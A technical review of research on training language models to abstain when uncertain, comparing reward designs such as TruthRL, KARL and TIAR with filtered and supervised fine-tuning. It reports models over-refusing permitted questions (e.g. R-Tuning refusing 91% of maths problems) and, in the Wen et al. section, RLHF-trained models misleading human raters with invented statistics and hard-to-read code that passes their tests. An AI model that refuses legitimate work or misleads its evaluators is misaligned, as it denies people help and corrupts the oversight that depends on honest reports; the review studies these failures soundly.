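Training on questions farther from the boundary helped by a few points, as An and colleagues expected. The benefit depends on having plenty of data, however. When they kept only the farthest eighth of the questions, the score on TriviaQA fell to 73.4, below that of R-Tuning without any selection. They tested GeoDe on models of up to 8 billion parameters, with short factual answers and questions about supplied passages.

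A much simpler filter, which keeps only the questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times, achieved almost half of GeoDe's gain on TriviaQA. It did at least as well as the version of GeoDe that uses the state after the answer. The filter needs only the ten samples that Cheng and colleagues' procedure already collects, with no access to the inside of the network.

Even with cleaner labels, the developer still has to choose how many refusals to include. An and colleagues trained models on 20,000 examples with different proportions of answers and refusals. Models trained on a larger share of answers gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, and no proportion eliminated both over-refusal and hallucination.

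## TruthRL and rewards that separate wrong answers from abstentions

A developer can give right answers, wrong answers and abstentions three different rewards instead of fixing the share of refusals in a training set. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with GRPO and compared the result with supervised, filtered and reward-based training on the same factual questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the three-part reward led to far fewer wrong answers than any other method. GRPO with a cruder reward made the model give more wrong answers than it did before training.

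### Three scores instead of two

The TruthRL reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also ran the same training with only two scores, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". GRPO converts either kind of reward into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

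Suppose the model gives one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers to a question. With three scores, the average reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83. With two scores, they are −0.5 and 0.87.

| Sample | Reward, three scores | Advantage, three scores | Reward, two scores | Advantage, two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | +1.51 | +1 | +1.73 |
| Abstention | 0 | +0.30 | −1 | −0.58 |
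| Wrong (each of two) | −1 | −0.90 | −1 | −0.58 |

So the same abstention becomes more likely under one reward and less likely under the other.

Under the TruthRL reward, an abstention has a positive advantage whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. As the example shows, this can happen in a group with at least one correct answer, although Wei and colleagues describe every such group as "anti-abstention". Abstentions did become rarer in these groups during training, which suggests that right answers usually outnumbered wrong ones there.

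The rewards also determine how sure a model should be before it answers. Let p be its chance of being right, a the reward for abstaining and c the penalty for a wrong answer, with a reward of 1 for a right one. Answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is more than a when

p > (a + c) / (1 + c)

For TruthRL, a is 0 and c is 1, so the break-even point is 50%. With only two scores, an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer, so a is −1. The break-even point is then zero, and any guess with some chance of being right is better than abstaining. A developer who wants a break-even point of 90% could raise c, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 9, or keep c at 1 and raise a, the reward for abstaining, to 0.8. In the worked example of filtering, the acceptance rate for abstentions set the same kind of threshold.

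Users can also set the threshold themselves. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Wu and colleagues in which the user states a level of risk t between 0 and 1, and an abstention earns 2t − 1. If a wrong answer earns −1, the break-even point is t.

### Why accuracy scores favor guessing

Wei and colleagues draw on *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an OpenAI paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues. It argues that training and testing usually count only correct answers, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. If a model has a 10% chance of getting each of 100 obscure dates right, guessing earns it 10 points on average, with no deduction for the roughly 90 wrong dates, while abstaining earns none.

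Schulman's argument was about people who write demonstrations without knowing what the model has learned. Kalai and colleagues' argument still applies when the model generates every sample, because the problem they describe comes from how answers are scored.

### Filtering and rewards on the same questions

Wei and colleagues trained their models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. They tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reason step by step and to answer "I don't know" if uncertain. They used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, to judge the answers.

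The comparison included several methods besides GRPO:

- **SFT** on the reference answers.
- **R-Tuning**, in its version with refusals.
- **RFT**, or filtered fine-tuning on the model's own reasoning. For known questions, the researchers kept a sample that reached the right answer, and for unknown ones they kept a sample that ended in "I don't know".
- **RLHF**.
- **RLKF**, a variant of RLHF in which the feedback depends on what the model knows.

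The table gives averages over the four tests for Llama 3.1 8B without access to documents. Truthfulness is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The abstention figures come from subtracting both percentages from 100.

| Method | Truthfulness | Wrong | Right | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | −20.9 | 53.1 | 32.1 | 14.8 |
| SFT | −50.3 | 75.2 | 24.8 | 0 |
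| RFT with abstentions | −25.1 | 56.8 | 31.7 | 11.5 |
| R-Tuning | −13.6 | 33.5 | 19.9 | 46.6 |
| RLHF | −37.1 | 57.8 | 20.7 | 21.5 |
| RLKF | −9.8 | 34.7 | 24.9 | 40.4 |
| GRPO, two scores | −26.7 | 63.3 | 36.7 | 0 |
| TruthRL | 10.5 | 20.5 | 31.0 | 48.5 |

A model that refused every question would have a truthfulness of 0, so TruthRL was the only method that did better than constant refusal.

Learning from wrong answers isn't enough to teach a model to abstain. GRPO with two scores used the model's wrong answers in training, but it eliminated abstentions. The trained model gave about 5 more right answers and 10 more wrong answers per 100 questions than the untrained model. It would still come first in a ranking by accuracy, ahead of a TruthRL model that gave a third as many wrong answers.

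Filtering didn't teach abstention here either, although the RFT training set contained abstentions. The RFT model abstained slightly less often than the untrained model and made more mistakes.

The model abstained about equally often after R-Tuning and after TruthRL, so the two methods can be compared on how well it chose when to abstain. It was right on 60% of the questions it answered after TruthRL and 37% after R-Tuning, a gap too large to explain easily by a difference in caution.

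But the labels may have put the supervised methods at a disadvantage. Wei and colleagues counted a question as unknown only if none of 256 sampled answers was right, so a question that the model gets right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of being labeled known. RFT and R-Tuning therefore trained the model to answer many questions on which it was almost always wrong, while TruthRL's rewards favored answering only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Cheng and colleagues had required ten right answers out of ten to count a question as known. With stricter labels, the RFT model would probably have abstained more, but Wei and colleagues didn't test this.

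R-Tuning may also have damaged the model's reasoning. None of the methods trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 83.0% on it before fine-tuning, 79.5% after RFT and 84.6% after TruthRL. It scored 16.3% after SFT, and 2.4% after R-Tuning because it refused 91% of the problems. SFT and R-Tuning used reference answers without any reasoning, so the models may have learned to skip it. RFT is the fairer comparison with TruthRL because its training answers included reasoning.

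The results for Qwen2.5 7B were closer. Without documents, R-Tuning gave slightly fewer wrong answers than TruthRL on average (11.3% against 12.9%), but only about half as many right ones (9.8% against 18.6%). R-Tuning scored higher on truthfulness for Natural Questions (−0.9 against −1.6) and MuSiQue (−0.7 against −1.7). It did so on MuSiQue by refusing about 96% of the questions, and refusing all of them would have scored even higher.

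When the prompt included retrieved documents, filtered fine-tuning (RFT) raised Qwen's average truthfulness from −7.9 to 11.0 but hardly changed Llama's, which went from −16.4 to −15.8. On Qwen, RFT gave more right answers than TruthRL (41.1% against 37.6%), though TruthRL's truthfulness was higher, at 23.1. The usefulness of a filter that keeps abstentions seems to depend a good deal on the model.

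### Labels, penalties and fresh samples

Wei and colleagues then tested variants of their method, using Llama with retrieved documents. In one, the reward also used the labels of known and unknown questions, giving +1 for abstaining on an unknown question. This raised average truthfulness from 4.5 to 11.7 when added to the two-score reward, but lowered it from 25.6 to 23.2 when added to the three-score reward.

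The researchers suggest that the labels were out of date because they described the model before training. The narrow definition of "unknown" may also matter, since the three-score reward already favors abstaining on questions that the model never gets right, so the labels add little. A developer can skip the labeling because the wrong answers in each group show how likely the model is to be right.

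Changing the reward for abstaining had roughly the effect the break-even rule predicts. These results are for CRAG, and the right-answer column is again the total minus the other two columns.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even point | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 |

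Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 removed 6.1 right answers and 3.6 wrong ones per 100 questions. About 63% of the lost answers were right, which is between the two break-even points, as expected. Raising it from −0.5 to 0 removed 1.1 right answers and 7.5 wrong ones. Only 13% of these lost answers were right, so the model trained with −0.5 had been making guesses that weren't worthwhile even under its lenient reward.

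Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. But their truthfulness score also counts an abstention as 0, so it favors the model trained with that reward. If the score counted an abstention as 0.5, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 for abstaining would score about 52 and the TruthRL model 49.

The choice of verifier mattered even more than the reward for abstaining. When a simple rule-based check replaced the model that judged answers during training, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the questions and got almost none right. This is probably because rigid rules reject correct answers with unexpected wording. If a verifier accepts only half of the right answers, a model that is right 90% of the time is rewarded as if it were right 45% of the time, so abstaining earns a higher reward on average.

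TruthRL also relied on fresh samples. DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs ended with an average truthfulness of −10.1. When Wei and colleagues repeated DPO with new pairs from the updated model, the score rose to 12.6 after three rounds but fell to −2.0 after a fourth. TruthRL, which samples continuously, reached 25.6. The RFT baseline also used samples drawn in advance, so its weak results could partly reflect old samples. A filter that resamples at every step and accepts abstentions half the time would be a closer match for TruthRL, but the comparison doesn't include one.

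Larger models gained less. On CRAG with documents, TruthRL raised the truthfulness score from 5.3 to 37.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 29.1 to 40.0 for Qwen2.5 32B.

### Tuning the reward for abstaining

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried a wider range of rewards on MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" to each question's four options and used GRPO to train two small models, Granite 3.3 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion).

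| Reward for abstaining | Break-even point | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

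A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. At −0.5, that is the break-even point, so abstaining never has a higher expected reward than guessing, and neither model abstained.

Granite changed abruptly from answering nearly every question to refusing nearly every question. About half of its answers were right, and a model with that accuracy that can't tell which answers are right should stop answering once the break-even point passes 50%. Qwen3 changed more gradually, presumably because it could better tell which of its answers were likely to be right.

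Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce mistakes without a severe loss of accuracy, but their experiment doesn't show that rewards taught either model to choose better which questions to answer. Qwen3 trained with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining gave 17 fewer wrong answers and 17 fewer right ones per 100 questions than the untrained model. With a reward of 0, it gave about 10 fewer right answers and almost as many wrong ones. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of several points could be due to chance.

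### Models that never abstain

GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model gives. On the open-ended problems in MATH, the untrained Granite abstained 0.03% of the time, even when its prompt allowed it to. With eight samples per problem, only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention. After GRPO with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, Granite solved 66% of the problems, got 34% wrong, and never abstained.

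Jha and colleagues then followed Goldberg's suggestion and trained the model on supervised examples of "I don't know" before using rewards. They assigned that answer either to a random 30% of the training questions or to the questions that Granite got wrong. Both versions made the model abstain, with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining.

| Training on MATH | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
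| GRPO only | 66.0 | 34.0 | 0 |
| Random refusals, then GRPO | 35.0 | 26.0 | 39.0 |
| Refusals on missed questions, then GRPO | 21.3 | 33.7 | 44.4 |

Compared with GRPO alone, adding random refusals removed 31 right answers and avoided only 8 wrong ones. Random refusals still did better than refusals based on what the model got wrong, which is surprising because Kang and colleagues had found that random ones teach a model to abstain indiscriminately. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the number of refusals. After supervised training on the questions it had missed, the model abstained about 60% of the time, and the rewards couldn't reverse this. They recommend using fewer refusals in supervised training.

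Supervised examples are less necessary when a model already abstains occasionally. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) used questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, such as one asking for the value of x² + y without giving y. Before training, its 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model refused 9.4% of such questions, so there were already some abstentions for rewards to reinforce.

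The reward was meant to make the model explain what was missing as well as refuse. On an unanswerable question, a refusal received 0.3, and a correct explanation added 0.7. On an answerable question, a right answer received 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal −1. Because a wrong answer scored better than a refusal on answerable questions, this reward trains a model to recognise faulty questions, not gaps in its own knowledge.

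The full method began with supervised training on 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, followed by GRPO. The table shows the results of leaving out parts of the method.

| Training | Right on answerable questions | Refused answerable questions | Refused unanswerable questions | Refused and explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| SFT only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
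| GRPO only | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| SFT on a larger set | 47.1 | 24.1 | 78.4 | 63.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

GRPO alone raised refusals of unanswerable questions almost as much as the full method, but the model rarely explained its refusals correctly. This fits Schulman's suggestion that a model learns how to express uncertainty from demonstrations and when to express it from rewards. The fit is imperfect because supervised training on a larger set of DeepSeek-V3's answers produced more refusals and more correct explanations than any other version in the table, though the resulting model scored 10 points lower than the full method on answerable questions.

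The model in the last row almost stopped refusing because GRPO trained it only on answerable questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics often uses only answerable questions too, so it can undo earlier training that taught a model to refuse.

### The abstention trap

Gao and colleagues, whose KARL method re-estimates what the model knows as it trains, also retested the TruthRL reward. They trained on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, without giving the model documents. Their two-score reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which GRPO treats the same way as +1 and −1.

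| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | −16.6 |
| Llama, two scores | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0 | 12.6 |
| Llama, TruthRL reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 | −21.5 |
| Qwen, two scores | 37.0 | 63.0 | 0 | −26.0 |
| Qwen, TruthRL reward | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 | 6.8 |
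| Qwen, KARL | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 | 2.1 |

The TruthRL reward again led to the fewest mistakes, but it also led to fewer right answers than the untrained models gave. Gao and colleagues found that early in training, most groups of samples with an abstention contained only abstentions and wrong answers. These groups push the model toward abstaining before it has had time to get better at answering. In a run with small batches of 64 questions, Llama soon abstained on every question. All its samples then earned the same reward, so learning stopped. The researchers call this the abstention trap.

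KARL's reward depends on the whole group. If at least one sample is right, right answers earn +1, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use the plain two-score reward so that the model keeps improving at answering. In the second, every question uses the KARL reward.

This lowers the break-even point. Take a group of eight in which the other seven samples are all attempts to answer. An abstention earns +1 only if those seven are all wrong, so answering is better when

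p > (1 − p)^7

which is true for any p above about 20%. If only three of the others are attempts, the break-even point rises to about 32%, and with one it is 50%. A KARL model should therefore be bolder than a TruthRL model at first and grow more cautious as abstentions spread. This may be why Llama still abstained on 50% of the questions, and got only 36.0% right, when Gao and colleagues used the KARL reward from the start without the first stage.

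When the first stage used the two-score reward on all the questions, Llama stopped abstaining and did not start again in the second stage.

Part of KARL's advantage comes from this lower threshold. Llama answered 13 more questions per 100 when trained with KARL than with the TruthRL reward, with about 8 more right answers and 5 more wrong ones. Those extra answers raised its score even under TruthRL's own scoring, so the TruthRL reward had made Llama too cautious. On Qwen, KARL's additional answers included more wrong ones than right ones, and the TruthRL reward scored higher by the same measure.

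Gao and colleagues nevertheless report that KARL did best on both models, because they use a different score:

reliability = (1 − abstained) × (1 − wrong) + abstained × right

Since the three shares add up to one, this simplifies to

reliability = right + abstained × (1 − abstained)

For a given share of right answers, the score is highest when the model abstains on exactly half the questions. Beyond that point, replacing a wrong answer with an abstention lowers the score. KARL's Qwen model abstained on 49.5% of the questions and scored 51.3, while the TruthRL version abstained on 83% and scored 26.0.

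KARL's advantage is clearer on tasks outside its training data. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the TruthRL reward made Llama abstain 28% of the time and lowered its accuracy from 64.3% to 53.4%, while KARL kept it at 62.5%. R-Tuning led to even more refusals. On a multiple-choice science test, the R-Tuning version of Llama refused 88% of the questions, although the untrained Llama answered 81.7% correctly.

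### Adjusting the advantage instead of the reward

Pan and colleagues start from the complaint that TruthRL gives an abstention the same reward on easy and hard questions. Their method, TIAR, estimates the difficulty of each question from the share of attempts in the group that are right, and adds to the advantage of each abstention

1 − 2 × (right attempts / all attempts)

In the group with one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, a third of the attempts are right. TIAR adds 0.33 to the abstention's advantage, raising it from 0.30 to 0.63. If two attempts had been right and one wrong, TIAR would have lowered the advantage from −0.30 to −0.63.

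The adjustment changes sign at 50%, just as the original advantage does, so TIAR keeps TruthRL's break-even point and only makes the advantage larger in the same direction. TIAR applies the adjustment after GRPO has computed the advantages, because a higher reward for abstaining would also raise the group's average. In the example, that would lower the correct answer's advantage from 1.51 to 1.35. Pan and colleagues tried the simpler method of adjusting the reward instead and found that it lowered accuracy by 0.76 points.

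They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 656 questions from CRAG and tested it on AbstentionBench, which includes questions with false premises, missing context and outdated information. They measured F1, which combines the share of the model's abstentions that were justified with the share of questions calling for abstention on which it abstained. TIAR did better than the TruthRL reward on 17 of 31 datasets. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because chance alone would produce a result at least this good more than a third of the time, and each method had only one training run.

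The table gives the filtered fine-tuning results as F1 scores for Llama on one dataset from each of the benchmark's six categories.

| Category | RFT | TruthRL reward | TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | 97.9 | 95.8 | 97.9 |
| Unclear intent | 85.9 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| Outdated information | 72.2 | 74.7 | 74.5 |
| Missing context | 76.1 | 78.9 | 77.6 |
| False premise | 57.1 | 58.0 | 58.2 |
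| Subjective question | 77.7 | 74.8 | 76.2 |

On Llama, RFT did better than the TruthRL reward in three categories and worse in three, with no gap larger than 3 points. On questions with an answer, RFT was less accurate in five of the six categories and equally accurate in the other. TruthRL's large lead over RFT in Wei and colleagues' tests therefore doesn't carry over to these questions. Many of them are unanswerable for anyone, so a model can learn to recognise them from their wording without assessing its own knowledge. On Qwen3 8B, RFT did clearly worse than the TruthRL reward on outdated information, false premises and subjective questions, so the tie on Llama may not be typical.

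### The same labels with imitation and with rewards

Most of these comparisons change both the labels and the training method at once. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) includes two baselines trained on the same data, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with GRPO. The labels in that data come from semantic entropy, a measure of how widely a model's sampled answers vary in meaning.

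An and Xu trained models on ParaRel's simple factual questions and tested them on three other datasets as well. The models labeled each answer "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counted as an abstention. The score combines how well a model still answers the questions it could answer before training with how well it abstains on the rest. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Training | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ (science exams) |
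|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| Entropy labels, supervised | 76.6 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| Entropy labels, GRPO | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| An and Xu's reward | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

On questions like those in training, supervised fine-tuning was slightly better than GRPO with the same data. On the other datasets, GRPO scored 9.5 to 26 points higher. For Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO scored higher on all four datasets, by 2.5 points on ParaRel and by 7 to 27 points on the others. This is some of the clearest evidence that abstention learned from rewards generalizes better than abstention learned from demonstrations, although the datasets and models were small.

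An and Xu's own reward judges each answer separately. The model answers a question ten times, and a second model groups the answers by meaning. For each answer, the model earns a point for saying "sure" if at least five of the ten agree with it, and for saying "unsure" if fewer do. For example, if six answers give 1710 as the year Rømer died and the other four give different years, the model earns points for saying "sure" with the six and "unsure" with the four, whereas a label for the whole question would be the same for all ten.

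However, the samples can agree on a wrong answer. If seven of the ten said 1712, each of the seven would still earn the point for saying "sure". An and Xu therefore add a reward for correct answers, but this reward can favor the right date only if at least one sample contains it.

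## Rewards that make models overconfident

Models trained on two common kinds of reward, human ratings and accuracy alone, tend to state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. People who rate answers may prefer a confident mistake to an honest hedge, and a reward for accuracy alone gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score. A reward can teach a model to abstain if it scores "I don't know" above a wrong answer, as TruthRL's does.

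### What a ranking leaves out

Schulman doubted that OpenAI's ranking-based rewards could teach a model exactly when to express uncertainty. According to The Decoder, he doubted this because the reward model gave no useful signal of how much better or more correct one answer was than another.

The Rømer example shows why the size of the difference matters. There, the reward model gave the right year a score of 2.0, the hedge 0.8 and the wrong year 1712 a score of −0.9. If the model has a probability p of naming the right year, naming one is better than hedging when

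p > (0.8 + 0.9) / (2.0 + 0.9) = 59%

Suppose raters seldom notice the mistake, so the score for 1712 rises to 0.6. The three answers still rank in the same order, but the break-even point falls to 0.2/1.4, or 14%. The model should then guess even if it will be wrong five times out of six. If the wrong year scored above 0.8, guessing would always score higher than not guessing.

If the scores differ by 0.2, raters choose the hedge over the wrong year 55% of the time. The break-even point therefore depends on how often raters catch a mistake, and a harmful mistake that is hard to spot barely lowers the model's reward.

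Long answers make this worse. Schulman noted that they usually mix true and false statements. In an extreme case, 100 lines of code may contain one error, which a rater comparing two programs could easily miss.

Diogo Almeida, who worked on InstructGPT, offered another explanation in a conference talk, written up in AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). He argued that a reward model can easily detect and penalize visible doubt, so a language model scores better by sounding sure. He gave no measurements, and his company sells a rival approach. InstructGPT's tendency to hedge too much is a partial counterexample. Human raters can favor doubt or confidence, depending on what they look for.

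### Reward models that prefer high confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report as evidence that RLHF makes models overconfident, possibly by concentrating their output probabilities. Concentrated probabilities alone don't show overconfidence, so a better test is the confidence a model states. Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer.

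Two models gave a range of confidence scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. After further training on human preferences, one with PPO and the other with DPO, they nearly always gave high scores.

To find the cause, the researchers took pairs of answers from a standard test for reward models and added a line stating a random confidence, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in this line, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with higher confidence, even if the test marked that answer as the worse of its pair.

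This is good evidence of a bias, but it doesn't show that human raters share it. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models rarely includes explicit confidence scores. The reward models were therefore scoring an unfamiliar kind of text, and may have favored answers ending in a 9 because it resembled a good grade.

Leng and colleagues then trained Llama3-8B with ordinary PPO and with two methods of their own, PPO-M and PPO-C. The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. A model that always reports 95% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an error of 35 points. All the models answered without reasoning first.

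| Test | Before PPO | PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 | 80.3 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 9.3 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 17.3 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 42.5 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Object counting | 50.5 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 38.5 | 33.2 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but here it lowered calibration error on four of the six tests. With Mistral-7B, it raised the error on five of the six, by less than 2 points each time.

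A model's calibration error can fall because its accuracy rises, even if it remains just as confident. When Llama reasoned step by step on GSM8K, PPO reduced its calibration error from 43.7 to 25.7 points, while its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was the sum of its accuracy and its error, or about 98% before PPO and nearly 100% after. The error therefore fell because the model was right more often.

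PPO-M changes the reward model. It fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better answer of each pair and low confidence on the worse one. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

reward = r + 2 × (r − recent average) × (s − 0.5)

where r is the score without the confidence line and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above the average gains 0.8 points if the model states 90% confidence. An answer one point below the average loses 0.8.

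Both methods reduced the calibration error on every test in the table, with little change in accuracy. But PPO-C's formula doesn't reward accurate confidence. Its adjustment is proportional to s − 0.5, so a model does best by stating 100% confidence whenever it expects to beat the average and 0% otherwise, never a value in between such as 70%. PPO-C also barely improved how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, the chance that a right answer carried a higher confidence than a wrong one was 58% with both PPO and PPO-C. The model seems mostly to have lowered its confidence on right and wrong answers alike.

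### Raters approving more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), real people checked the answers, and the researchers knew which answers were correct. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

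Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B on demonstrations, then applied PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule after seeing that their raters usually wrote two or three simple tests.

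The raters were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes. They earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the model they were checking. The table gives percentages before and after PPO.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | Rater errors, before | Rater errors, after |
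|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0 | 65.1 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7 | 70.2 | 40.8 | 48.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6 | 47.9 | 31.3 | 45.7 |

Raters approved 6 to 14 more answers per 100 after PPO, although the models' accuracy barely rose. The first two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in approval there can't come from better answers.

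Before PPO, the model's arguments for a wrong answer sometimes switched to supporting a different answer halfway through. Afterwards they were more consistent, and some contained invented statistics that raters found persuasive. The model's programs also became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test that a rater wrote. Raters spent slightly longer on the later programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, so they weren't putting in less effort.

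Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models improved at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than PPO itself.

However, the raters worked under difficult conditions. Even before PPO, they misjudged about two in five reading answers, while random guessing would have misjudged half. With more time or better tools, they might have resisted the arguments. Both models were also small, and the programming reward was only a stand-in for human approval.

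A filter based on the same ratings would also have let many mistakes into the dataset, because these raters approved 41% to 47% of the reading model's wrong answers before PPO. But a filter uses the ratings only once, so it is less exposed to this problem than PPO.

### PPO and DPO on truthfulness

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with each algorithm on five sets of preference data. PPO did better on average across all their tests, but it scored 2.5 points lower than DPO on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. The model scored 56.6 on TruthfulQA before this training.

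| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| Chatbot Arena | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Nectar | 68.1 | 60.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 69.3 | 71.5 |

More than half of the average gap comes from the Nectar dataset, and without it the gap would be about 1 point. With UltraFeedback, the best dataset, PPO was more truthful than the other algorithm. On three of the five datasets, PPO made the model more truthful than it had been before. The choice of data changed PPO's score by up to 17 points, much more than the choice of algorithm did. Both algorithms also learn from the worse answer in each pair, so the comparison can't measure how useful those answers are.

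### The hallucination tax

A confident tone doesn't raise the score when a verifier checks answers against a reference, but the two-score reward still trained models to guess on factual questions. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect of such a reward on unanswerable questions.

Researchers used PPO to train four small models on about 40,000 competition math problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on problems with missing or contradictory information.

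In one test problem, someone writes a set of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, which leaves an average of 35 7/17. Which number did they erase? In the original version, the integers start at 1, so the answer is 7. Shi and colleagues removed that condition. The trained model assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37. The integers from 27 to 44 without 37 do have the right average, but the model had no grounds for choosing 18.

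All four models refused less often after training. On a set of unanswerable word problems, for example, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. Shi and colleagues call this decline the hallucination tax. They report that refusal rates could fall by more than 80%, but that is a relative figure, and the models seldom refused even before training.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only a refusal earned the reward. The table compares the results with ordinary training. The accuracy columns show averages over five mathematics tests.

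| Model | Unanswerable math refused, ordinary | With 10% unanswerable | Unanswerable factual questions refused, ordinary | With 10% unanswerable | Accuracy, ordinary | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% | 52.8% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% | 53.4% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% | 33.8% | 31.8% |
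| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% | 49.4% | 47.2% |

The change restored refusals in the three larger models and lowered their accuracy by 2 to 4 points. The smallest model needed 30% unanswerable problems before it refused reliably. With 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by about 10 points.

Refusals also rose on factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, and Shi and colleagues conclude from this that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But every factual question in their tests was unanswerable. A model that refused everything except mathematics would have scored 100%, so the result doesn't show whether the models recognised what they didn't know or just refused too much.

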